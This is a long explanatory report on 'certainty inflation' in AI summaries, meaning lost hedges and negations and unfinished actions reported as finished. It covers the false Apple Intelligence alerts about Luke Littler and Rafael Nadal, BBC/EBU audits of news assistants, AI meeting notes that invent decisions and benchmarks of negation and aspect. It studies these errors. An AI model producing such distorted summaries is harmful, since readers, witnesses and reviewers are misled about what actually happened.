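If scientists use language models to write or edit their abstracts, certainty inflation might also appear in published papers. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. It compares abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones, counting ten hedges, including "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely". The rate of hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

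Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture would have increased assertive words too, so the pattern is consistent with language models removing caution. But researchers competing for places at conferences could cut hedges without adding words like "prove". The drop is also small in absolute terms, from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four, given an average abstract of 177 words.

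This evidence is only indirect, because it compares different papers from before and after ChatGPT. An abstract with no hedge may accurately describe a result that needs none. To find certainty inflation, someone would have to compare each abstract with its paper, or with the draft the scientists gave to a language model.

Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Those abstracts would have had to lose practically all their hedges to cause the 22.8% fall in hedging on their own. Either AI editing was more widespread than that estimate, or something else contributed to the decline.

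### When a lost hedge doesn't matter

Some hedges have little effect on meaning, especially in speech. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small language model summarize the transcripts of 74 long medical videos in Japanese. They counted conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I wonder", separately from formal ones, such as "probably" and "it is considered that". Conversational hedges fell from more than 40 per 1,000 words to about 9. Formal hedges became more common, but the overall rate of hedging still fell.

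The total number of hedges fell steeply in the summaries, but words expressing certainty also became less frequent. Much of the change was probably a shift from speech to written prose, in which people rarely write "kind of". The fall in hedges alone therefore doesn't show that the summaries had become much more confident.

When another model had to identify videos containing harmful misinformation, it missed 1 of 64 using the full transcripts and 32 of 64 using the summaries. Wake and colleagues conclude that greater certainty doesn't explain the difference. The summaries had less emotional and social language and more technical and institutional terms, which may have made false claims look respectable.

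Their list of conversational hedges also includes the Japanese for "might", and dropping that word can turn a possibility into a fact. The published totals count it together with fillers like "kind of", so they don't show how often the summaries made that change.

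## News alerts, meeting notes and what readers remember

Someone who glances at a news alert on a locked phone, or reads the notes of a meeting that nobody recorded, has less to check the summary against than a scientist who can open the paper being summarized.

### The Luke Littler alert

On Friday 3 January 2025, some BBC News app users received an iPhone alert that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final the night before, but the final was still hours away. The original story was about the semi-final, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Apple Intelligence, the AI software on newer iPhones, had summarized several of the app's alerts in one message.

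The other two items in the message, about South Korea and flu, were accurate. On the same day, a summary for some users of the BBC Sport app correctly had Littler facing Michael van Gerwen in the final. But it also falsely reported that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay", apparently because of a story about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

The Littler alert could count as an error about which match he won, because he had won a different match. It is also a modality flip, because it reported that he had won a final that nobody had played yet. A deletion could have caused it. For example, cutting "semi-final" from the invented headline "Littler wins World Championship semi-final" gives almost the same alert. The software could also have started from a statement that Littler had reached the final and added that he won it, in which case a rule against deleting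 words would not have prevented the error.

Littler did win that evening, so checking the alert against Saturday's results would not have revealed the error.

Apple had declined to comment on earlier mistakes, including a false headline that Luigi Mangione, a suspect in the murder of an American health insurance executive, had taken his own life. After the Littler alert, Apple sent the BBC a statement, which appears in 9to5Mac's *Apple promises software update to address Apple Intelligence notification summary complaints*. Apple said the features were in beta testing, that it was continuously improving them, and that an update "in the coming weeks" would make it clearer when a text was an AI summary.

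Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. Apple said it was working on improvements for a future update. According to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*, a trial version of the iPhone software turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps, put the remaining ones in italics and added a warning that they might contain mistakes.

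Silicon Republic noted that summaries continued for other apps. There, too, it matters whether an action is done, planned or only possible. If a phone shortens "I might be able to collect the children" to "Will collect the children", the children could be left waiting at school. Readers can't tell from italics and a general warning which word may be wrong.

These errors also matter to news organizations, because the alerts appear to come from their own apps. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* surveyed 2,000 UK adults in May 2025. Many assumed that AI summaries of news were accurate. When they saw errors, people blamed the news providers as well as the AI developers.

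### AI assistants and news questions

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, have also studied AI assistants that answer questions about the news. *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) reports on research that the BBC began in December 2024. For a month, researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to the BBC's website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists then reviewed the answers for accuracy, impartiality and representation of BBC content, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses*.

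The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, as Advanced Television (2025) reports in *Study: Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants*. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or didn't appear in the article.

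In a much larger follow-up, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, and the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it.

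Gemini accounted for much of that, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The other three assistants were each below 25%, and averaged about 17% if all four supplied equal numbers of answers. The drop from 51% to 45% between the two studies is only weak evidence of improvement, because the follow-up covered many more languages and news organizations.

None of these figures measures how often modality flips occur. An answer could count as having a significant issue for crediting the wrong broadcaster or for reporting a proposed law as passed. The 19% figure for factual errors is closer, but it also includes wrong numbers and dates.

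Both studies are relevant to a related problem, old news presented as current. Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, said after the first study that assistants "do not make a distinction between current and archive material", as Press Gazette reports. Suppose a council plans in March to close a library and drops the plan in June. An assistant that finds only the March article might say in July that the council plans to close the library. A program that compares this answer with the article would accept it, because the two match even though the answer is now wrong. Catching the mistake requires checking the article's date and looking for later news.

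A forecast stated as fact may also fall into a category that makes the error sound minor, even though changing how confident a forecast is changes its content. The EBU and BBC's guide to the assistants' errors lists "over-confident tone" among operational issues, near "irrelevant or inappropriate language".

These percentages are for assistants from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. When it published the results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

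### Why agreement in a meeting is hard to record

A news article is finished before software summarizes it, but people in a meeting may not have settled among themselves what they agreed to.

Suppose the chair of the village hall committee says that somebody ought to get a second price for the roof. Ms Okafor says, "Yeah, I could ask my cousin." The chair says "Great" and moves on to the car park. An AI note-taker then writes:

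> Decision: get a second quote for the roof.
> Action: Ms Okafor to get a quote from her cousin.

Ms Okafor's "yeah" may mean only that she was listening. Her "I could" may have been an offer or just thinking aloud. The chair's "great" could accept an offer or just close the subject. A nod or a doubtful tone might have made the meaning clear to the people in the room, but neither appears in a transcript. The members might still disagree afterwards about what was meant, just as the readers in de Marneffe, Manning and Potts's study disagreed about single written sentences.

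Agreement can also be spread across a meeting. Someone makes a proposal, someone else adds a condition ten minutes later, and the chair reopens the question at the end. Whether "let's do it" is a decision depends on who says it and on unstated rules. A transcript can also introduce mistakes, because "can" and "can't" sound alike in fast speech.

The usual layout of AI notes makes this worse. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) describes a meeting recap system built on a language model. People at Microsoft assessed its designs for their own work meetings. Such recaps commonly include action items, which are often just a name and a task, such as "Ms Okafor: get quote". That format leaves no room for "offered to" or "if she has time", so anything listed as an action item looks like a commitment.

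Researchers who study meeting summaries have error categories that could include this mistake, but none specific to it. *What's under the hood* (2024) has a category called "incorrect reasoning", where a model draws conclusions that the discussion doesn't support, which would include a decision that nobody made. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) would probably count such a decision as a hallucination, a category broad enough to include a wrong date. It also has a category for misrepresenting the order or logic of a discussion. If a committee approves a plan and then changes its mind, notes that reverse the order would report the abandoned plan as the outcome.

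In *What's Wrong?* (2024), GPT-4 read meeting summaries, with the transcripts where necessary, and answered yes or no for each type of error. A "yes" for hallucination would not show whether the notes contained a false decision or a misspelled name.

No study appears to have counted how often AI notes turn suggestions into decisions or offers into commitments. The closest figures are CONFIT's counts of tense and modality errors, which cover only 20 meetings.

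Both *What's under the hood* and *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* count a missing decision as an error. This is sensible, but a developer who adjusts a note-taker to miss fewer decisions could also make it record more decisions that nobody made. A fair test would count both kinds of error.

People in the meeting can make it easier for the software to summarise commitments correctly. The chair can finish by asking, "Ms Okafor, will you get a quote by Friday?" If she says yes, the transcript contains an explicit commitment. If she says she only meant to mention her cousin, the committee learns before the notes go round that she hasn't agreed to get a quote.

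### A car accident and a road sign

An experiment published in September 2026 gives some reason to doubt that people who attended a meeting will notice mistakes in the notes. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) examined both the mistakes in AI summaries of a video and how a mistake affected people who had watched it.

They used two 25-second animated videos. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The main difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other has a yield sign (give way, in Britain).

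ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized two videos five times, for a total of 20 summaries. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the prompt asked for neutral, factual summaries of at least 300 words, with no speculation. Each summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

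Most of this has little to do with event status, but one summary changed a completed action into one that didn't happen. It said the pedestrian did not enter the roadway, although the pedestrian plainly walks into the road.

The 20 summaries are a poor guide to how often AI makes such mistakes with text. A model has to recognize what is happening in a video before summarizing it, so it may have misread the pictures. The researchers also used only two short clips and one prompt.

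For the memory experiment, 360 adults in the United States watched one of the videos. They returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it and answer 12 two-choice questions about the video. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian-language *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, reports that 331 people finished and that the analysis covered the 328 who passed the attention checks.

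The researchers edited a single summary written by ChatGPT so that some participants read about the sign they had seen and others about the wrong one. They told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had.

Of the readers whose summary had the right sign, 83.6% answered the question about it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary had the wrong sign. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high with the accurate summary. Readers remembered other things well, averaging 91.4% on the remaining 11 questions.

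The wrong summary may not have caused all of the 39-percentage-point gap. People who read the accurate summary had just been reminded of the right answer, so their 83.6% accuracy was probably higher than it would have been unaided. If, for example, 70% would have answered correctly with no reminder, the wrong summary lowered accuracy by 25 points and the accurate one raised it by 14. A third group, reading a summary that didn't mention the sign, would have separated the two effects.

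SmarterArticles describes 44.8% as worse than a coin toss, but the difference from 50% could easily be chance if about half of the 328 participants read the wrong version. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the summary replaced a memory. Some viewers may have missed the sign and relied on the summary because it was the only information they had.

Knowing that AI had written the summary didn't help readers much. When the sign was wrong, 46.3% of readers told that AI wrote the text answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had, and the difference wasn't significant. This is discouraging for Apple's plan to label its summaries more clearly. But Apple's label also warned of possible mistakes, which might have more effect than naming the author.

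### Would a modality flip have the same effect?

The experiment shows that a plausible wrong detail in a summary can affect what eyewitnesses report, but it didn't test a change from "may" to "did".

An older experiment is a little more relevant, because it changed only a verb. As SmarterArticles recounts, in 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Some were asked about cars that "smashed" into each other, while others heard a milder verb such as "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film.

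Timing probably matters too. In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran experiments with stop and yield signs on more than 1,200 people and found that misleading information had a larger effect when it came just before the memory test than when it came immediately after the accident. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary and took the test in the same session, so their result may overstate the effect of meeting notes that arrive the afternoon of the meeting but don't need to be recalled until the following month.

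PsyPost reports an experiment that is closer to reading the news. Participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, some read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with an AI, and in some of these groups the AI included false information. Even small amounts of misinformation in the conversations could increase false memories. Each group had only 36 people, and the falsehoods were deliberate, but the result suggests that memory for written facts is vulnerable as well.

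The effect of a flip probably depends on the reader. Ms Okafor is likely to remember that she never agreed to replace the boiler, because the job would have fallen to her. A member who was half listening might accept the notes. The difference between "may" and "will" is also harder to picture than a road sign, so it may be easier to forget.

Researchers could test directly whether inaccurate notes change what people remember of a meeting. Participants would watch a recording in which a committee gives a builder permission to start on a roof if the insurer agrees. One group would then read accurate notes, another would read that the builder is starting on Monday, and a third would read notes that leave out the roof. A day later, all three groups would say what the committee had decided.

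### Whether human review is enough

Organizations often rely on a person to check what AI has written, but Sim and colleagues warn that AI's mistakes may distort that person's memory. According to SmarterArticles, police officers in several American states file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. An officer who reviews such a draft is also a witness. If the draft includes "the man reached for the door" when the man only said he would, reading it could affect the officer's later testimony.

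The experiment tested human review only indirectly, because participants answered questions about the video from memory instead of correcting the summary. A reviewer with the recording could look at the sign. The results are a reason to distrust review from memory, especially when the reviewer reads the summary first, but they provide much less evidence about review against a recording or transcript.

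One committee member could write down the decisions before opening the AI notes, then find where in the recording people agreed to each decision and action item. It is better to ask "What did Ms Okafor actually say?" than "Does this look right?", because a sentence that wrongly reports an action as completed usually does look right. In Handler and colleagues' experiment, most cuts of words like "tomorrow" also looked right.

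Adding more reviewers may help less than expected if they have all read the same notes. Several members might falsely remember approving the boiler because of one wrong sentence in those notes, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

News alerts are even harder to review. The BBC notes that most people's summaries are probably unique, because each phone combines a different set of alerts, so an editor could not check them all in advance. Readers would have to open the app and read the story to catch an error, and they have little reason to do so after seeing an alert that Littler has won.

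## Why models lose negations and treat unfinished actions as finished

A faulty summary rarely shows whether the model misread the source or read it correctly and then wrote something else. To look for causes, researchers have mostly used much shorter tests, in which a model fills in a missing word or answers a question about a sentence or two. Many of these tests deal with negation, and fewer deal with actions that a text leaves unfinished.

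### Filling in the blank after "not"

BERT, the early model that researchers later trained to label event factuality, learned by guessing words blanked out of ordinary text, so it is easy to test with a sentence that has a gap in it. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) took sentences from psychology experiments on people and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to a true and a false ending. *Life after BERT* (2022) gives "Salmon is a fish/dog" as an example. In positive sentences like this one, BERT gave the true ending the higher probability every time. In negated sentences like "Salmon is not a fish/dog", where "dog" is the true ending, it gave the false ending the higher probability every time.

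Ettinger also tried a few sentences that someone might have a reason to say, such as one about rockets that "aren't very slow". The larger of two versions of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all of these sentences that were negated, but in none of the negated sentences in a less natural set. This matters for summaries because people seldom write "not" without a reason. Members might expect the chairs to have arrived, so the village hall minutes record that the supplier has not sent them.

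Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much bigger test, with 42,867 negated sentences about facts. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the biggest group of facts, its first choice stayed the same 45% of the time when the researchers added "not", compared with 89% for another model. BERT did sometimes respond sensibly, completing "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and the negated version with "Ferrari".

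Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text for a model to learn from. They trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorized most of what it had seen but did badly on new sentences of both kinds, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether rarity is the problem. But when they trained BERT to label sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly, which suggests it could learn what "not" does when taught directly.

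### From CondaQA to the models of 2026

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasovic (2022), in *CONDAQA*, tested negation in whole paragraphs rather than by having models fill in one word, and used more than 200 negative expressions. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), they collected 1,289 Wikipedia passages, and crowdworkers edited each one. One edit removed the negation, another changed which part of the sentence it applied to, and a third changed the wording but kept the meaning. The expressions included "a lack of" and "instead of", so a program that only looked for "not" would do poorly.

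CondaQA also measures whether a model answers the same question correctly for every version of a passage. Suppose that in one passage the supplier has not sent the chairs, and in an edited version it has. A model that answers "no" to "Are the chairs in the hall?" both times gets one answer right but no credit for consistency.

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3 and similar models were still insensitive to negation. More recent results depend heavily on the test.

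*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna got the first question right, it gave the same answer to the negated question 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time, and six open models did so 37% to 71% of the time. The more confident an open model was in its original answer, the more likely it was to repeat it.

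"What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, so these figures may be less alarming than they sound. Some people would assume the "not" was a typing error. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately ignored whether they sounded natural. They didn't measure how people answer the questions.

A month earlier, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) ran a different test in *Not What You Meant*. They gave models sets of rules such as "x is true if y is not true" and told them how to interpret "not". Under one interpretation, anything that can't be proved is false, and another allows the answer to be undetermined. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the stated interpretation every time. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the interpretation.

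So Claude Sonnet 5 can reason correctly about "not", but doesn't always take it into account. In Bao and colleagues' test, the instructions drew attention to "not", and no familiar answer competed with the correct one. In Yoon and colleagues' test, "Madrid" competed strongly with the correct answer. A summarizer usually hasn't been told to watch for negation, but the source normally makes clear why the "not" is there.

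Question wording can also make models look worse than they are. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on "probably", "might" and "must", with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where the answer was "yes" and one on questions where it was "no". Only nine beat the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 57%.

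Many of the errors came from negated questions. Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when a question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so the test may be marking an ordinary English "yes" as wrong.

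The results for plain questions are more relevant to certainty inflation. Some of these questions asked whether an event that will "probably" happen is certain, or whether one that "might" happen is probable. On all the plain questions where the conclusion didn't follow, Opus 4.7 correctly said "no" 87% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 65%. These figures also include questions that test a fallacy about combining two probable events, so they don't show how often the models confused "probably" with "certainly".

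Commercial models have generally handled negation better than open ones. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested models' ethical judgments. Open models endorsed an action 29% of the time when the question said that people "should" do it. When the question said that people "should NOT" do it (rob a store, for example), open models rejected the prohibition, in effect endorsing the action, 80% of the time. Commercial models did this far less often.

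### "Was building" and "built"

Negations are easier to check for than unfinished actions because a checker can look for a word such as "not". The difference between "was building" and "built" is only in the form of the verb, and whether it matters depends on the verb.

Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. If a boy was running in the park, then he has already run there, because running is an activity, with no built-in end point. But a carpenter who was building a gazebo may never have built it, because building a gazebo is an accomplishment, which is complete only when the gazebo exists.

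The linguist David Dowty proposed in the 1970s that "was building a gazebo" describes something that would end in a finished gazebo if nothing interrupted it. That implied ending may be part of why models treat the action as finished. Plans also point towards an outcome, but *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) notes that a statement with "will" supports conclusions about the outcome only if we know from common sense that such events almost always go ahead.

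Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested whether models handle the difference correctly. They chose 100 verbs of each kind and used each verb in two situations, one where something interrupts the action and one where the text doesn't say how it ended. This gave 400 items.

| Situation | Example (reworded) | Conclusion to judge | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
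| Accomplishment, interrupted | The carpenter was building a gazebo when a storm wrecked the roofless frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |
| Activity, interrupted | The athletes were running on the track when a hailstorm began. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| Accomplishment, outcome not stated | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
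| Activity, outcome not stated | The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |

Ma and Miyao tested seven open models with seven to nine billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They told the models to act as a strict logician, use only the text and make no common-sense assumptions. The models had to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown".

Their first measure is the teleological bias rate, from the Greek for "goal". It is the share of accomplishments that a model wrongly treats as completed:

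bias rate = "True" answers / number of accomplishment items

The second is the aspectual awareness gap, which shows whether a model treats the two kinds of verb differently. It uses the items where the text doesn't state the outcome:

gap = share of activities answered correctly − bias rate

Qwen2.5 7B accepted 97% of the activities and 53% of the accomplishments, so its gap is 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44. A perfect model would have a gap of 1, and a model that always answers "True" would have a gap of 0. The table gives the results with the basic instructions.

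| Model | Activities accepted (correct) | Accomplishments accepted (wrong) | Gap | Accomplishments accepted despite an interruption (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 53% | 0.44 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 94% | 0.06 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 97% | 0.03 | 46% |
| GLM-4 9B | 100% | 97% | 0.03 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 98% | 0.00 | 51% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 100% | 98% | 0.02 | 57% |
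| DeepSeek 7B | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 47% |

Six of the seven models answered "True" to almost every question. Their near-perfect scores on activities therefore show very little, because a program that always answered "True" would do just as well.

Errors about interrupted accomplishments are harder to excuse. Even when the text included a storm destroying the frame, the models answered that the carpenter had built the gazebo in 46% to 75% of cases. The interruption lowered this rate substantially for six models but had no effect on Qwen2.5.

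Ma and Miyao also report that the models gave the expected answer of "False" to these items 3% to 47% of the time. That measure is too harsh because it counts "Unknown" as wrong. The carpenter could have started again after the storm and finished the gazebo, so a strict logician might well answer "Unknown". The share of "True" answers is a better guide because nothing in the text supports that answer.

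### Which verbs cause the most trouble

When something interrupted the action, the models correctly answered "False" for 46% of accomplishment verbs describing motion towards a goal, such as "cross", but for only 18% of those describing creation, such as "build". Ma and Miyao suggest that the idea of an object coming into existence influences a model's predictions especially strongly.

The evidence for this is thin. The comparison uses only eight motion verbs, against 39 creation verbs, and two of the seven models got none of the eight right. The categories are also loose. "Locate" counts as a motion verb, and "plan", "measure" and "count" as creation verbs. When the text didn't state the outcome, motion verbs were ahead by only about seven percentage points.

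If the difference is real, it would affect many of the sentences people ask AI to summarize, because minutes and project updates often mention things that somebody is writing, designing or building.

### Prompts that replace one error with another

Ma and Miyao then tried three more elaborate prompts. One explained the rule about activities and accomplishments. Another asked the model to reason step by step about whether the action had an end point and whether anybody had reached it. The last asked it to list three ways in which the action could happen without the result, and then to answer. These are the results for two of the models, where the outcome was not stated:

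| Prompt | Llama 3.1: accomplishments accepted (wrong) | Llama 3.1: activities accepted (correct) | Qwen2.5: accomplishments accepted (wrong) | Qwen2.5: activities accepted (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98% | 98% | 53% | 97% |
| Rule explained | 45% | 99% | 9% | 72% |
| Step by step | 33% | 65% | 3% | 37% |
| List three failures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The prompt about failures eliminated one error but caused the opposite one. Llama 3.1's answers no longer treated the carpenter's gazebo as built, but they also no longer treated athletes who were running as having run. The gap was 0.00 both before and after the prompt because the answers first supported both conclusions and then supported neither. Reports of the gap should therefore always include the two figures used to calculate it.

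The error comes partly from the prompt, which requires three situations in which athletes were running but did not run. No such situations exist, so a model that follows the instruction has to invent them, which is likely to lower its confidence in the correct conclusion.

Explaining the rule worked better than Ma and Miyao's discussion suggests. It widened the gap for six of the seven models, and for Llama 3.1 it more than halved false completions without loss on activities. But it hardly helped Mistral, which still accepted 94% of the accomplishments, and DeepSeek still accepted all of them.

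Telling a summarizer to "never assume that an action was completed" might stop it from reporting unfinished actions as finished, but it could also produce notes saying that volunteers "may have" washed the cups when the minutes record that they did. An instruction with examples of verbs for both finished and unfinished actions seems safer, though nobody appears to have tested one on summaries.

### Larger models and human readers

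Size made a large difference in Qwen2.5, the one model family that Ma and Miyao tested at several sizes. With the basic prompt, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) treated every accomplishment as completed. The rate was 53% at 7 billion parameters, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. The two largest models still accepted at least 92% of the activities, so their lower rates didn't come just from rejecting more of everything.

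The rate rose twice as model size increased, although Ma and Miyao describe the improvement as steady. Almost all of the gain after 7 billion parameters came between 14 and 32 billion. Interruption items remained difficult. The 32-billion model gave the expected answer to only 53% of them, and the 72-billion model to 43%.

Because the correct answers come from linguistic theory, the study doesn't show whether people would do any better. An earlier experiment in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people. It used 16 short stories, each in two versions. In one story, Lena "ran down the stairs" in one version and "was running" down them in the other. Seven models, including GPT-4o, judged phrases such as "Lena downstairs" and "Lena not downstairs".

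After "ran", the models did about as well as people. After "was running", they judged "Lena not downstairs" to be true only 18% of the time, compared with 71% for people. They correctly rejected "Lena downstairs" 35% of the time, compared with 61% for people.

The scoring exaggerates the models' failure. If Lena was running down the stairs, she may or may not have reached the bottom, and Ma and Miyao would call the answer unknown. De Langis and colleagues allowed the answer "Can't Decide" but counted it as wrong. People still did much better on the same test, though they were far from perfect, which suggests that human readers also treat some unfinished actions as finished. *CoRE* cites research in which world knowledge affected how people understood such verbs, and a language model's understanding differed from theirs.

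No known test of unfinished actions covers the frontier models of late 2026. Performance improves with model size, so these models would probably do much better than the small ones on Ma and Miyao's items. Results on negation call for caution, however, because Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% on one negation test and still made frequent errors on another.

### Does the model register the difference?

There is good evidence that models' internal calculations distinguish "sent" from "not sent", so a failure to do so is probably not why they lose negations. They may still fail to distinguish "was building" from "built", which could be one reason they treat unfinished actions as finished.

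*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models gave a higher probability to a correct ending than to a wrong one. For the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for example, "mammal" is correct and "frog" is wrong. The models were right on at least 92% of the prompts without a negation but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%.

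The researchers also found that "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. Suppose a model assigns "frog" 50 times the probability of "mammal" without the "not", and twice the probability with it. The "not" has had a large effect, but the model still writes "frog".

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the later stages of the model's calculation, where some components favour words that often appear together, such as "amphibian" and "frog", even when the prompt contains "not". When they switched off the later components that carry information between words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. This was still far below accuracy on positive prompts, so these shortcuts explain only some of the errors.

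Yoon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that "not" changes the internal state of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in much the same way across many questions. Removing this change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. When the model wrongly repeated an answer, the change still had effects, but they were weaker than when the model answered correctly.

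They also found that the model tends to fall back on the same alternative answer. A model that often answers "Paris" will do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain, and badly when the question is about France. Training the model to make a bigger correction when it was more confident evidently strengthened a signal for "not" that it already had. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on one set of questions, and from 47% to 85% on sets it hadn't trained on, while its general abilities hardly changed.

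The direct evidence is much weaker for unfinished actions. Ma and Miyao measured the similarity between models' internal vectors for pairs such as "was building" and "built". The typical similarity was about 0.75 for verbs of creation and 0.78 for verbs of motion. The models made more mistakes with creation verbs even though the vectors were slightly further apart, so Ma and Miyao argue that the mistakes come from how models use the distinction rather than from a failure to represent it.

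But the vectors came from BERT, not from any of the seven models that made the mistakes. The comparison also covers only four groups of verbs, and the relationship isn't statistically significant. Similarity is also a crude measure. In *Manufactured Confidence*, hedged and confident sentences had very similar vectors, yet a simple classifier could separate them perfectly.

Ma and Miyao's own prompts provide better evidence. With the rule explained, Llama 3.1 accepted 99% of the activities but only 45% of the accomplishments, so it must have had some ability to tell the two kinds of verb apart. It didn't apply that ability with the basic prompt, where it accepted 98% of both.

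### Expecting success, or following a simple rule

Ma and Miyao think that models tend to treat goals as reached. People tend to write about projects that succeeded, so a model trained on their writing would learn that somebody who was building a gazebo usually finished it. This would explain why a model can output that the carpenter built the gazebo even when its input mentions the storm.

A simpler explanation, which Ma and Miyao also mention, fits most of the same results. A model may infer "did" from "was doing" because the two sentences share nearly all their words. It would then accept the inference equally for activities and accomplishments, as six of the seven models nearly did, without any expectation of success. The difference between creation and motion verbs counts against this explanation, but that difference is small where the text doesn't state the outcome.

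Testing actions with different chances of success would help to separate the two explanations. "Volunteers were washing the cups" describes a job that people nearly always finish, while "volunteers were raising a million pounds for a new hall" describes one that often fails. A model that relies on how likely an action is to be finished should treat the first as completed more often than the second, while a model that only matches words should treat them alike.

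### What models learn from summaries

A summarizer could also recognize a qualifier but leave it out because it was trained on flawed reference summaries that did the same. Tests on clinical text suggest that recognizing uncertainty doesn't guarantee preserving it.

Habits learned from summaries can't be the main explanation for the results on "not", because those tests didn't involve summaries. Zhou and colleagues traced the shortcuts they found to pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of general text before developers train it on particular tasks. Habits learned from summaries could still add errors of their own, especially in a frontier model that reasons well about "not" when asked to.

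The causes can also overlap. If people mostly write about projects that succeeded, training text could make a model more likely both to predict success and to describe work as finished. The best-supported explanation for lost negations in open models is that the model detects "not" but often gives more weight to a familiar answer. For unfinished actions, the evidence doesn't yet distinguish a tendency to predict success from simple word matching.

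The percentages in these tests don't measure how often summaries contain errors. A test question requires the model to judge a sentence such as "The carpenter built a gazebo", whereas a summarizer can copy "was building" without determining whether the work was finished. A longer document may also include the outcome later in the text. In CONFIT's check of chat summaries, tense and negation errors were both rare.

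To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could give one model the same short report twice, first asking whether the gazebo is finished according to the report, then asking for a summary in a fresh session. A model that answers "no" and then writes "the carpenter built a gazebo" can make the distinction but loses it when summarizing, so developers should look at how it learned to summarize. If it answers "yes", better summaries in the training data might not be enough, because the model makes the mistake even when it isn't summarizing.

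## Clinical summaries: possible diagnoses and planned tests

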